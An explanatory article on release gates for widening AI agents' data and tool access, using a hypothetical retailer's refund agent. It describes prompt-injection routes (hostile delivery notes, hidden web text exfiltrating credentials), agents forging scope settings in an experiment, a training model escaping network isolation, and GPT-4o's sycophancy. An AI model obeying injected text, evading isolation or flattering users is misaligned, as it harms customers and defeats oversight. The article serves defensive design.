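# Release gates for AI agents: how safety conditions on wider data and tool access are set, enforced and lifted

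## What is a release gate for an AI agent?

A release gate is a decision point at which access stays as it is unless someone shows that stated conditions are met. Software companies have long used gates before releasing new versions of their products. An AI agent also needs them at other times, because its operator can make it much riskier without changing the model, for instance by letting it read customers' records or pay out money. The conditions may include a test result or the repair of a known fault. Any unmet condition or open problem that is enough on its own to keep a gate closed is called a blocker.

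### Agents, tools and access

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and using tools to complete a task. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on a similar definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, after avoiding the word for years because people used it so loosely. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, splits the loop into steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also excludes simple chatbots.

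Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the path in code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A tester can list a workflow's paths and try them, but an agent's paths aren't written down in advance. Testing each tool separately therefore doesn't test the sequences in which the model may combine them.

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The model itself only produces output. Surrounding software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that output into an action and feeds the result back to the model. OpenAI separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which do things like send a message or update a record. Its third type is agents that serve as tools for other agents. A guide by the engineer Chip Huyen, summarised in *Agents*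 (Willison, 2025), similarly separates read-only actions from write actions, comparing them to a machine's sensors and actuators.

Two further terms describe the extent of an agent's access. Its retrieval scope is the set of documents and records it can look up. This scope can grow without any new tool. For example, a query that used to return one customer's orders will return everyone's if an engineer loosens the filter. A customer-facing action is anything the agent does that changes something for a customer, such as a refund, a cancellation or a binding answer. An agent can give a binding answer without an action tool. With only a set of help pages and a chat window, it can misstate the returns policy, and the company may have to stand by what the agent said.

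### A retailer's support agent

A hypothetical retailer has a support agent that handles 20,000 conversations a day, 2,000 of which include a refund request. The retailer widens the agent's access in stages without changing the model.

- At stage A the agent answers from public help pages. It can be wrong, but it cannot leak a record that it cannot read.
- At stage B it reads the customer's orders and account. It can now disclose them to the wrong person.
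- At stage C it issues refunds of up to €50.

In stage C, the retailer would lose €100,000 a day if the agent paid the full €50 on every refund request. If the agent wrongly paid one request in a hundred, it would make 20 bad refunds a day, costing at most €1,000. These figures assume that refunds happen only when customers ask for them in the ordinary way, but the agent can use the refund tool in all 20,000 daily conversations. If somebody found a wording that reliably produced a refund and posted it online, the retailer could lose up to €1 million a day even at one refund per conversation, because the €50 cap limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds.

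Whether the retailer should ever reach stage C is open to dispute. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre co-wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out stage C and probably stage B, since order histories are personal data. OpenAI, which sells the models that power such agents, gives refund approval as an example of work worth handing to one. The agencies leave some room for this, because they also recommend phased deployment with progressively increasing access and autonomy. Phased deployment means little without gates, because access then increases whenever somebody finds it convenient.

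### Why a new tool is a release in its own right

Passing the tests at stage B does not mean a model has passed them for stage C, even if the model is unchanged, because the tests measured the model together with the tools and data it had at the time. Much of what an agent can do depends on those surroundings. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, argues that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changes around the model, such as persistent memory, standard tool interfaces and explicit control logic. In one example, a programming agent has to add a feature to a large body of code. The task is much easier with stored knowledge of the project, reusable instructions and well-defined tools than with a bare prompt, though the base model may be the same. The review is about reliability, not harm, but if new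 surroundings can make an unchanged model more useful, they can probably also make it more dangerous.

New access also gives attackers more ways to misuse the agent. The main worry is prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions when it reads the material containing it. At stage A the retailer wrote all the help pages, and the only outside text is the customer's own message. At stage B the agent also reads fields that outsiders fill in, such as delivery notes and reasons for a return, and any of these could carry an instruction. At stage C the same instruction can move money. If the agent gains the power to issue refunds on Tuesday, a line in a delivery note telling it to refund the order is harmless on Monday but costs €50 on Tuesday, even though neither the model nor the note has changed.

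The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that every component of an agent widens its attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can get in. One of their scenarios resembles the retailer's case. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier, reviews that component's privileges poorly and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then use account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and can reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, so it shows a possible route but not how often attackers take it.

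In August 2025 Anthropic piloted Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model operate a web browser, and said it had to fix vulnerabilities before making the extension generally available. Its testers had tried 123 prompt-injection cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safety mitigations, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. Mitigations reduced this to 11.2% in the mode where the extension acts without human intervention, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate". Both rates are for deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions would go wrong. Anthropic later said that browsers are hard to defend because every page, advertisement and embedded document may carry hostile instructions, and an agent that follows them can take many different actions.

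By the general release, which Anthropic announced in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack from the evaluation it had first developed for the pilot succeeded against three newer models. That is a large improvement, but its cause is unclear because the models had changed since the pilot and Anthropic ran this evaluation in the harness of another product, Claude Cowork. The evaluation also tested kinds of attack that Anthropic had known about since the pilot, and new ones might succeed more often. The order of events matters more than the final score in deciding what counts as a release. Anthropic held back wider access to a tool because of problems that arise when a model uses it, and testing the model in a plain chat window would not have found them.

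### The five parts of a gate

The practice comes from ordinary software. The Fedora Project, which publishes a free version of the Linux operating system, holds a Go/No-Go meeting before each public release and does not ship while an accepted release-blocking bug remains unaddressed. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, which dates from around 2005, covers matters such as load tests and what happens when a machine fails. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, the company has sometimes made up to 70 launches in a week, and a dedicated team of engineers acts as gatekeeper, signing off on those it judges safe. The team tries to keep the checklist short and wants each question to be justified, ideally by a past launch disaster.

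Fedora's procedure fits on one page and contains everything a gate needs: a change that triggers it, a condition, evidence, an owner and a consequence if the condition fails. The table compares it with a gate that the invented retailer might place between stages B and C.

| Part | Fedora's public release | Retailer's refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each Beta or Final release | The agent is about to gain the power to issue refunds |
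| Condition | No accepted blocker bug remains unaddressed | Wrong refunds stay under a limit fixed beforehand, and no known injection produces a refund |
| Evidence | All validation tests for that phase, complete | Test results for the exact model, tools and instructions that will go live |
| Owner | The quality assurance team, then a unanimous declaration with Development and Release Engineering | A named manager with authority over payments |
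| If the condition fails | The whole release slips by one week | The agent stays at stage B and staff go on issuing refunds |

The trigger needs more care for an agent than for an operating system. Google counts as a launch any new code that introduces an externally visible change to an application. A refund tool meets that definition easily. A loosened database filter may not, since an engineer can change a setting without writing new code, and customers may notice nothing until the agent reads out a stranger's address. A trigger for agents therefore has to mention access as well as code. (How an organisation sorts small changes from large ones is a separate matter.)

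According to the Fedora Project's *Fedora Release Criteria*, writing the condition down early reduces subjective decisions at the last minute and makes it clear whether a given bug should hold up the release. Fedora's quality assurance team withholds approval if it finds an open blocker or if the tests are incomplete, so missing evidence counts against the release. In many informal reviews, by contrast, a launch goes ahead because nobody in the room objects.

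The gate owner is the named person or body with authority to keep the gate closed. Fedora's rules allow "no room for discretion" at the meeting itself, but people use discretion earlier, when they decide which bugs are blockers. The Fedora Project lets its three teams carry a bug over to a later milestone if it was proposed as a blocker five days or fewer before the meeting, or if nobody can fix it in reasonable time. The teams must first agree that the bug violates the criteria. They may then weigh its severity, how many users will encounter it and the consequences of a delay. This is an early form of waiver, a recorded decision to proceed although a condition is not met, and it suggests that even a strict gate needs an official way to make exceptions.

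Without the last part, the consequence, the other four amount to a tracking evaluation, a test whose result is recorded but cannot by itself stop a release. The retailer could run excellent refund tests every week, send the results to a responsible manager, and still switch on the tool on the planned date regardless of the results.

Unlike Fedora's release gate, a gate for an agent can close again after it opens. Once Fedora's teams declare a release ready, they cannot reverse the decision, even if later tests fail, because copies have begun to spread to servers around the world. A retailer can withdraw its agent's refund tool after granting it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend continuous evaluation partly so that operators know when to withdraw access.

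### Runtime approval and monitoring

Runtime approval is a person's consent to one action while the agent runs, such as a particular customer's refund, whereas a release gate determines whether the agent may have the refund tool at all. OpenAI recommends human oversight of sensitive or irreversible actions, including order cancellations, large refunds and payments, until confidence in the agent has grown. Claude for Chrome included action confirmations by default, and its settings let users grant or revoke access to particular websites.

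An organisation can use runtime approval as one condition of a gate, and open stage C only if a member of staff confirms each payment. This is safer but expensive, because at one minute per request, confirming 2,000 requests a day takes about 33 hours of staff time, or just over four full shifts. The retailer will soon want to drop the confirmations, at least for small sums. Doing so widens the agent's access again, so it needs its own gate even though the tool and the model stay the same. Willison's objection to the browser extension was specifically to the version that acts without asking.

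The people who approve single refunds also cannot stand in for the gate owner. Each sees one case at a time, and a case can look reasonable even when the overall pattern is bad. If the share of wrong refunds doubled from 1% to 2%, four people handling 500 requests a day each would get about ten wrong ones a day instead of five, and might well not notice.

Monitoring means observing the agent after it has the access. It can reveal patterns that individual approvers miss, and it can provide evidence for the next gate or a reason to close the current one. But it starts only once customers are exposed, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. If the retailer's auditors review refunds every morning, a fault that appears just after the review can go unnoticed for a whole day. At ordinary demand, that would affect 2,000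 requests and up to €100,000 in refunds.

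## Which changes need a gate, and how is a blocker written?

Operators often change an agent that is already working. In one week the retailer might correct a typo in the agent's instructions, connect a courier's tracking service, loosen a database filter and switch to a newer model. Staff would soon start bypassing the gate if every change had to pass a full one, but with no gates at all the agent could be given the refund tool without a safety check. The retailer therefore has to decide which changes trigger a gate, and then word each blocker so that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it still applies.

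### Sorting changes by risk

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, divides changes to an agent into three tiers in its guidance *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*. The last column applies these tiers to the retailer.

| Tier | Changes covered | Required before release | Retailer's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Minor wording edits to prompts, logging settings | Automated tests | Correcting a typo in the greeting |
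| Medium risk | New tool integrations, restructured prompts, adjusted model parameters | Automated tests and peer review | Connecting a second courier's tracking service |
| High risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a new model, altered guardrails | Automated tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner | Adding the refund tool, or dropping staff confirmation of small refunds |

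Automated tests come first in every tier. They include minimum evaluation scores, checks that old behaviour still works, security scans and performance benchmarks, and a change that fails them never reaches a reviewer. AWS warns that people start to bypass the process if every change needs human sign-off, and that important changes don't get a close review if a new tool gets the same light check as a wording edit. Operators should also define and test a rollback for every type of change, so that they don't discover during an incident that it is broken.

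Edits near the boundary between tiers are the easiest to misclassify. A low-risk edit is supposed to be one that can't materially change the agent's behaviour, but an edit's length doesn't show whether it can. Suppose the instructions allow a refund "if the customer reports damage and sends a photo", and an editor deletes the last four words. The agent now pays refunds on the customer's word alone. The retailer could avoid misclassifying such edits by treating any change to a sentence about money, identity checks or personal data as high-risk.

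Retrieval scope is a bigger gap, because none of the three lists mentions access to data. An engineer who loosened a database filter could honestly conclude that the change belongs in no tier. AWS tells organisations to spell out their own criteria, so the retailer's high tier should include any change that lets the agent reach more customers' records or more kinds of record. Raising the refund cap from €50 to €200 probably already counts as altering a guardrail. It should, because the maximum cost of 2,000 refund requests in a day would rise from €100,000 to €400,000.

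### Tools that are dangerous together

Classifying changes one at a time misses tools that are dangerous only in combination with others. Suppose the retailer's agent, at stage B, can already read customers' home addresses and delivery notes written by outsiders, and then gains a tool that opens couriers' tracking pages on the web. A hostile note could tell the agent to open a link containing the customer's home address, and whoever runs that website would find the address in the server's log. A reviewer who looks only at the new tool could miss this risk and classify the change as an ordinary tool integration.

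In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is open to data theft because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text and can't reliably distinguish the two. Almost any connection to the outside can carry the stolen data, including a request to load an image or a link that the user clicks.

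Sometimes a single tool supplies all three. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a connector through which an agent could read a public bug report filed by an attacker, look up private code and then publish that code in a proposed change. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* relays a later demonstration by PromptArmor against Google's programming tool Antigravity. Instructions hidden in one-pixel type on a web page could make the tool collect a user's credentials and code and send them out through its browser.

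Filters meant to recognise hostile text reduce the risk but don't remove it. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 64%.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published that October, turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

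- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check must validate its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message. The designer can block the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having a person check each draft going to a stranger, and any one of these is enough.

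Willison's version is about stolen data. Meta's version includes the words "change state", so it also covers an agent that does damage without sending any data out. This matters for the retailer because a delivery note with malicious instructions could lead the agent to issue a refund without leaking any records.

The rule is quick to apply as a trigger. The retailer labels each tool and data source with whichever of the three properties it brings, then combines the labels. Any change that would give the agent all three properties goes to the high tier, however small the change looks by itself. Reading the labels for ten tools takes a few minutes, whereas those tools form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible trios, too many to review one by one.

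Customers' messages are untrusted input from the start, and stage B adds private data. Whether stage B already has all three Rule of Two properties depends on the chat window. If replies go only to the logged-in customer and can't contain outside images or links, the retailer can argue that the agent does not communicate externally, although that argument fails if an impostor has logged in. Adding either the tracking tool or the refund tool would give the agent all three properties. Under the Rule of Two, then, every refund should go through a person or another reliable check from the start of stage C.

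An agent can satisfy the rule and still do harm. Meta states that the rule doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly click through a warning. At stage A, the agent could repeatedly misstate the returns policy while having no more than two of the properties. The retailer therefore needs both the tiers and the combination rule, and should apply whichever is stricter.

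### New users and new settings

Access can also widen when a model moves to a new setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review precedes each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes, which are closed environments with restricted permissions. During internal deployment, it monitors the model closely and tests its alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. During external deployment, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by customers at scale.

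The internal stage is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, frontier training environments at OpenAI have no live internet connection, but employees using a model internally may give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. A company whose only gate is at public launch would give the model all that access without a review. The retailer could make the same mistake by running a "staff-only trial" of stage B on the live customer database, because the agent would be reading real people's orders from the first day.

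In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for a trigger during the research stage too: structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. A model can gain abilities during such a run while its permissions stay the same. OpenAI would like the documentation to meet the standard of a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but calls that an aspiration for now.

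### From a level of access to a single blocker

Once a change has triggered a gate, someone has to write down what would open it. A useful model comes from agents that run computer networks and cloud services, where one wrong setting can cut off thousands of users. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose an "operational assurance contract" for each level of autonomy. They define level $k$ as

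$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

where $T_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools that only read, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ the set that can change something, and $G_k$ the set of gates that nobody can bypass. The model does not appear in the formula, so adding a write tool is enough to create a new level, and the operator has to say which gates go with it.

The full contract adds the required evidence, a budget that limits what the agent may do, duties for rollout and rollback, and an audit record. For stage C, the retailer's contract might read as follows:

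- **Allowed tools:** order lookup for the logged-in customer, and refunds of up to €50.
- **Required evidence:** test results for the version that will go live and, for each refund, the order record that justifies it.
- **Gates:** the blockers on wrong refunds and on prompt injection.
- **Budget:** at most €120,000 in refunds a day.
- **Rollout and rollback:** 1% of conversations at first, with a return to stage B if a limit is broken.
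- **Audit:** a log of every refund and the messages that led to it.

The budget leaves room for all 2,000 ordinary requests at the €50 maximum. If a wording always produces a refund, the budget limits the loss to €120,000 a day, compared with €1 million under the cap alone.

Bilal and colleagues also distinguish the power to propose a change from the power to carry it out. This suggests an intermediate step for the retailer, in which the agent drafts refunds and staff issue them. Bilal and colleagues label the contract as their own synthesis, so it is a template without a track record. None of the 13 working systems their survey examined had been evaluated across the whole chain, from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback.

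A blocker is one line of such a contract, and it needs a measure, a threshold, test conditions, an owner and an expiry. Many organisations would instead write a condition like "the agent is safe with customer data", but two managers could read the same test results and disagree about whether that is true. AWS lists checkpoints without criteria as a common mistake, because approvers who have no objective standard make inconsistent decisions.

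The first step in rewriting the condition is to specify what "safe" should rule out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take, so security teams have to verify on whose behalf it acts. The retailer's agent acts for the logged-in customer, so anyone else's record is outside its authority, even if the database would return it.

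| Element | The rewritten blocker |
|---|---|
| Measure | Test conversations in which the agent retrieves or discloses any part of a record belonging to someone other than the logged-in customer |
| Threshold | None in 1,000 |
| Test conditions | The exact model, instructions, tools and database filter that will go live. In 500 conversations the customer asks for another person's details, and in 500 a delivery note or return reason contains a hostile instruction |
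| Owner | The head of data protection, by name |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools or filter |

The measure includes retrieval because an agent that retrieves another customer's record without disclosing it may disclose it if someone words the request differently. Retrieval is also easier to check, since the database log records which customer's data the agent requested and nobody has to interpret a conversation. A threshold of zero makes sense here because a correct filter should make the failure impossible, although a clean run of 1,000 does not prove that the true rate is zero. For wrong refunds, a threshold of zero would probably keep the gate closed permanently, so the retailer would have to choose a tolerable rate. The expiry prevents a test from March from opening a gate in October, after the agent has changed.

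The rewritten blocker is more precise than the vague sentence but covers fewer problems. It leaves out an impostor who logs in with a stolen password and personal data that leaks through a web link, both of which the vague sentence covered, at least in principle. The retailer can write further blockers for the problems it has thought of, but not for those nobody foresaw.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

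OpenAI ran into this difficulty with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The case concerns a chatbot's personality rather than an agent's tools, but few companies have described a failed launch decision in such detail. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

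The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used in training to steer a model towards some responses and away from others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

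OpenAI gave different weight to several kinds of evidence before the launch. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly dealt with direct harm by malicious users. Staff also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how two versions do with real users. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

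The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on these impressions. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

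The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used them as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If people tend to reward flattery, that bias raises the model's score in both training and the test, so the test can't reveal it. The retailer would have the same problem if it judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction, because an agent that refunded everyone would score very well.

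The tests for hallucination and deception were tracking evaluations. It makes sense to start that way because a new test may be unreliable, and a team needs some history before it can set a sensible threshold. But a test can remain a tracking evaluation for years while managers come to regard it as protection. The retailer could guard against this by giving each one a deadline for its owner to either set a blocking threshold or write down why not.

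### Are qualitative blockers arbitrary?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking concerns. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A ...". It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and planned an optional "alpha" phase for interested users to try some models early.

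One objection is that a blocker of this sort is arbitrary. A tester's feeling that something is off has no threshold, another tester might not share it, and a developer whose launch is stopped can't know what to fix. The testers in April 2025 turned out to be right, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble. If testers feel uneasy before most launches, their unease is weak evidence of a problem.

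Numeric conditions are also partly open to this objection. Somebody chose the 1,000 conversations in the retailer's blocker, and 800 would have been as easy to defend. OpenAI has used both scores and less measurable conditions in its commitments. In an earlier safety update, it promised not to release a model that crossed a "Medium" risk threshold until safeguards brought its score back to "Medium". The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* instead rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The score is easier to check, but it still depends on the scorer's judgement. The later wording makes both the judgement and the room for disagreement obvious.

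Some writers accept the vagueness so that companies can start early. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI companies' early safety commitments to the first version of a product, released to find its faults. He thinks critics should pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often a company revises its commitments and whether it lists and resolves the open questions. This is a fair defence of a first draft, but it gets weaker each year the wording stays the same.

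Scores alone may also miss some of a model's behavior. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Anthropic called for expert review alongside longer tests.

A company can make the decision much less arbitrary by fixing the procedure in advance, even if it can't specify what the objections will be. Suppose that five experienced members of the retailer's support staff each read 40 test conversations, without seeing any satisfaction scores, and that the gate stays closed if at least two of them object. Each objector has to point to particular conversations, which gives the developers something to investigate. If each reader wrongly objects to a good version 10% of the time, and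 they judge independently, the rule stops a good version about 8% of the time. Letting any one reader stop the launch would raise that to 41%, but it would also catch more real faults. If each reader has a 50% chance of noticing a fault, at least two will notice it 81% of the time, and at least one will 97% of the time. The retailer can choose between the rules according to whether a delay or a missed fault would do it more harm.

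### Has OpenAI kept the promise?

The public record doesn't settle this. OpenAI's later *How we measure alignment*, which covers the system cards (published safety reports) for GPT-6.2, describes tests of whether a model circumvents restrictions, misleads users, takes improper actions, coordinates with other agents without authorisation or violates its behavioural requirements. These tests are much broader than the behaviour testing of April 2025. Sycophancy isn't listed by name, but it may fall under behavioural requirements, since OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages it.

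OpenAI is less clear about whether any of these tests can stop a launch. It says it tracks them across models and deployments to understand progress and identify regressions, which is close to how it described its non-blocking tests in 2025. It also says deployment decisions draw on much more than test scores, including observations from internal use and adversarial testing. This fits the promise to take qualitative signals seriously, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to blocking a launch over any particular signal.

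OpenAI has shown that it will stop work after a clear failure. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got around its network isolation and gained limited internet access. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days according to IT之家. But the promise was about launches, and about a harder case, in which the metrics look good and only the testers are uneasy. A system card that lists a sycophancy test would not show whether OpenAI would keep the promise either, because a reader can't tell from the list what the company would have done after a bad result.

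Outsiders may soon be able to say more about OpenAI's safeguards and launch decisions. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards from within. One of them, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The same article reports a lawsuit in which California alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The case could make internal launch decisions public.

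## What must be shown before an agent may read more?

The retailer's first gate comes before stage B, when the agent starts to read customers' orders and accounts. The agent could then show a record to the wrong person or misinform a customer about their own order.

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's agent, "Where is my coat?" The harness first checks whose records the agent may see. A search then finds entries that match the question, the harness copies them into the model's context (the text the model works from), and the model writes a reply. Each step can fail separately, so the retailer needs evidence that each one works.

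### Whose permissions the lookup uses

The easiest way to connect an agent to a database is to give it its own account. Arceo and Narsing (2026) warn in *Securing the Agent* that tools then run with the agent's credentials instead of those of the person asking. Because any customer may write in, the retailer's agent account would need access to every customer's orders, and the database would return a stranger's order as readily as the customer's own.

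Many systems have the caller name a customer and then check that the caller is entitled to that customer's data. This works for an ordinary program, because its code determines whom it names. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, point out that a language model chooses the name after reading text that outsiders may have written. If $\mathcal{E}(p)$ is the set of customers whose data account $p$ may read, a single successful prompt injection can reach

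$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

which means every row belonging to every customer $t$ in that set. For the agent's own account, the set is the retailer's whole customer base. For the logged-in customer's account, it is one person.

Baig and colleagues therefore remove the customer's identity from the request. The tool becomes "get my orders", with no field for naming a customer, and the server takes the identity from the verified login. In their experiment, agents that had the field and a plausible pretext tried to read out-of-scope data in 26 of 41 trials. The tool served all 26 requests because the account was entitled to the data. Without the field, agents could not make such a request through the tool. They still got around this restriction in 12 of 56 trials by forging a scope setting that they could write to, so the identity also needs cryptographic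 protection.

Sometimes several people will see the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that when Bob emails Alice and copies in Charlie, an assistant helping with that email should use a document only if all three may read it. The retailer has the same problem when a customer copies their partner into an email thread about a birthday present.

### What the index holds

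Agents often search an index, a copy of the material arranged so that software can find passages quickly. The index ranks passages by how well they match the question, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing write the condition for a safe search as

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

The system may return a document $d$ from the collection $D$ only if its relevance to the query $q$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and the policy $P$ permits user $u$ to read it. Ordinary relevance ranking addresses only the first condition.

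To test the second half, Arceo and Narsing invented three departments with 100 documents each and asked 300 questions on behalf of people seeking another department's material. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the check was on. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Ordinary use would leak less often, because these questions all targeted forbidden material. The check also relies on every document carrying the right owner's tag. If the retailer attached a guest order to the wrong account because of a mistyped email address, the wrong customer could still see it even if the check worked perfectly.

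A permission check doesn't help either when the permissions are too broad. A salary spreadsheet can sit for years in a folder open to the whole company without anyone noticing, because nobody looks there. *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (Office365ITPros, 2025), an article on a website for Microsoft administrators, reports that an earlier Microsoft app called Delve exposed sensitive documents this way, and that Microsoft 365 Copilot proved even better at finding them. The retailer should therefore audit who can open each source before adding it to the index.

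An index can also fall out of date. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compares a system that keeps its search index, database and cache in separate services with one that uses a single database. It identifies seven ways the separate services can become inconsistent with each other, and none for the single database. At the retailer, a stale entry could lead the agent to tell a customer that a parcel is in the warehouse when it left yesterday.

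Contradictory documents cause similar errors. If the index holds both last year's returns page, which allows 30 days, and this year's, which allows 14, a question about returns will match both and the model may quote either. Giving each document an owner and an expiry date would help the retailer remove the old page.

### How Microsoft limits what Copilot can search

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an organisation's emails, chats and files, including those on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The analysts Directions on Microsoft (2024) report that some customers found it returned sensitive files that had been shared too widely. Microsoft first responded with Restricted SharePoint Search, which Topedia's *Restricted SharePoint Search will be retired in SharePoint Online* dates to March 2024.

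With Restricted SharePoint Search on, Copilot and organisation-wide search cover an allowed list of at most 100 sites. Users can still find their own files, files colleagues shared with them directly, and content from sites they often visit. Microsoft's *Curate the allowed list for Restricted SharePoint Search* presents the list as a way to give organisations time to audit permissions, which makes it close to a release gate. But Microsoft left the feature off by default, so an organisation that did nothing got the wider scope.

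The replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, has been generally available since May 2025. Administrators now choose which sites to hide, and all the others stay searchable. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* advises them to compile a selective list of sites first, using tools such as SharePoint's data access governance reports. Hiding a site doesn't change its permissions, so anyone with access can still open its files. Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers less accurate and complete.

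A list of hidden sites, the newer control, suits a company with thousands of sites better than a list of 100 allowed ones. But it is less safe for forgotten sites, which stay searchable until an audit finds them, whereas an allowed list leaves them out of the general search.

Microsoft has since changed what the restriction covers and who can control it. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was closing an exception that let files from hidden sites appear in Copilot if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. *Site admin control for restricted content discovery* (2026), a Microsoft notice from March, describes how central administrators can let the people who run each site switch the restriction on or off. These site administrators must give a written justification, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't require them to show that anyone has repaired the permissions, so they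 could widen Copilot's scope by writing only "team needs Copilot".

Microsoft has blocked new activations of the older feature since 31 July 2026 and will switch it off on 31 January 2027. It won't transfer customers' settings, and it warns in *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) that restricted content may become discoverable if they take no action. For an organisation that still relies on the allowed list, access will therefore widen on that date even if its audit is unfinished, whereas a release gate would keep access restricted until the audit was complete.

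### What reaches the model

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts a fixed rule at the last point where the harness can exclude a record before it enters the model's context. The wording of the request is not an input to the rule, so rephrasing the request cannot change the result. An accountable authority writes the policy that the rule enforces.

For business databases, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three checks: whose records the user may see, which areas of the business, and which fields. The retailer's customer could see their own orders, but not the fraud team's notes about them or a full card number. These checks have to come before the agent offers a choice between possible matches. Otherwise, when a customer asks about "the Jansen order", the agent might ask which of three Jansens they mean, revealing that the other two are customers.

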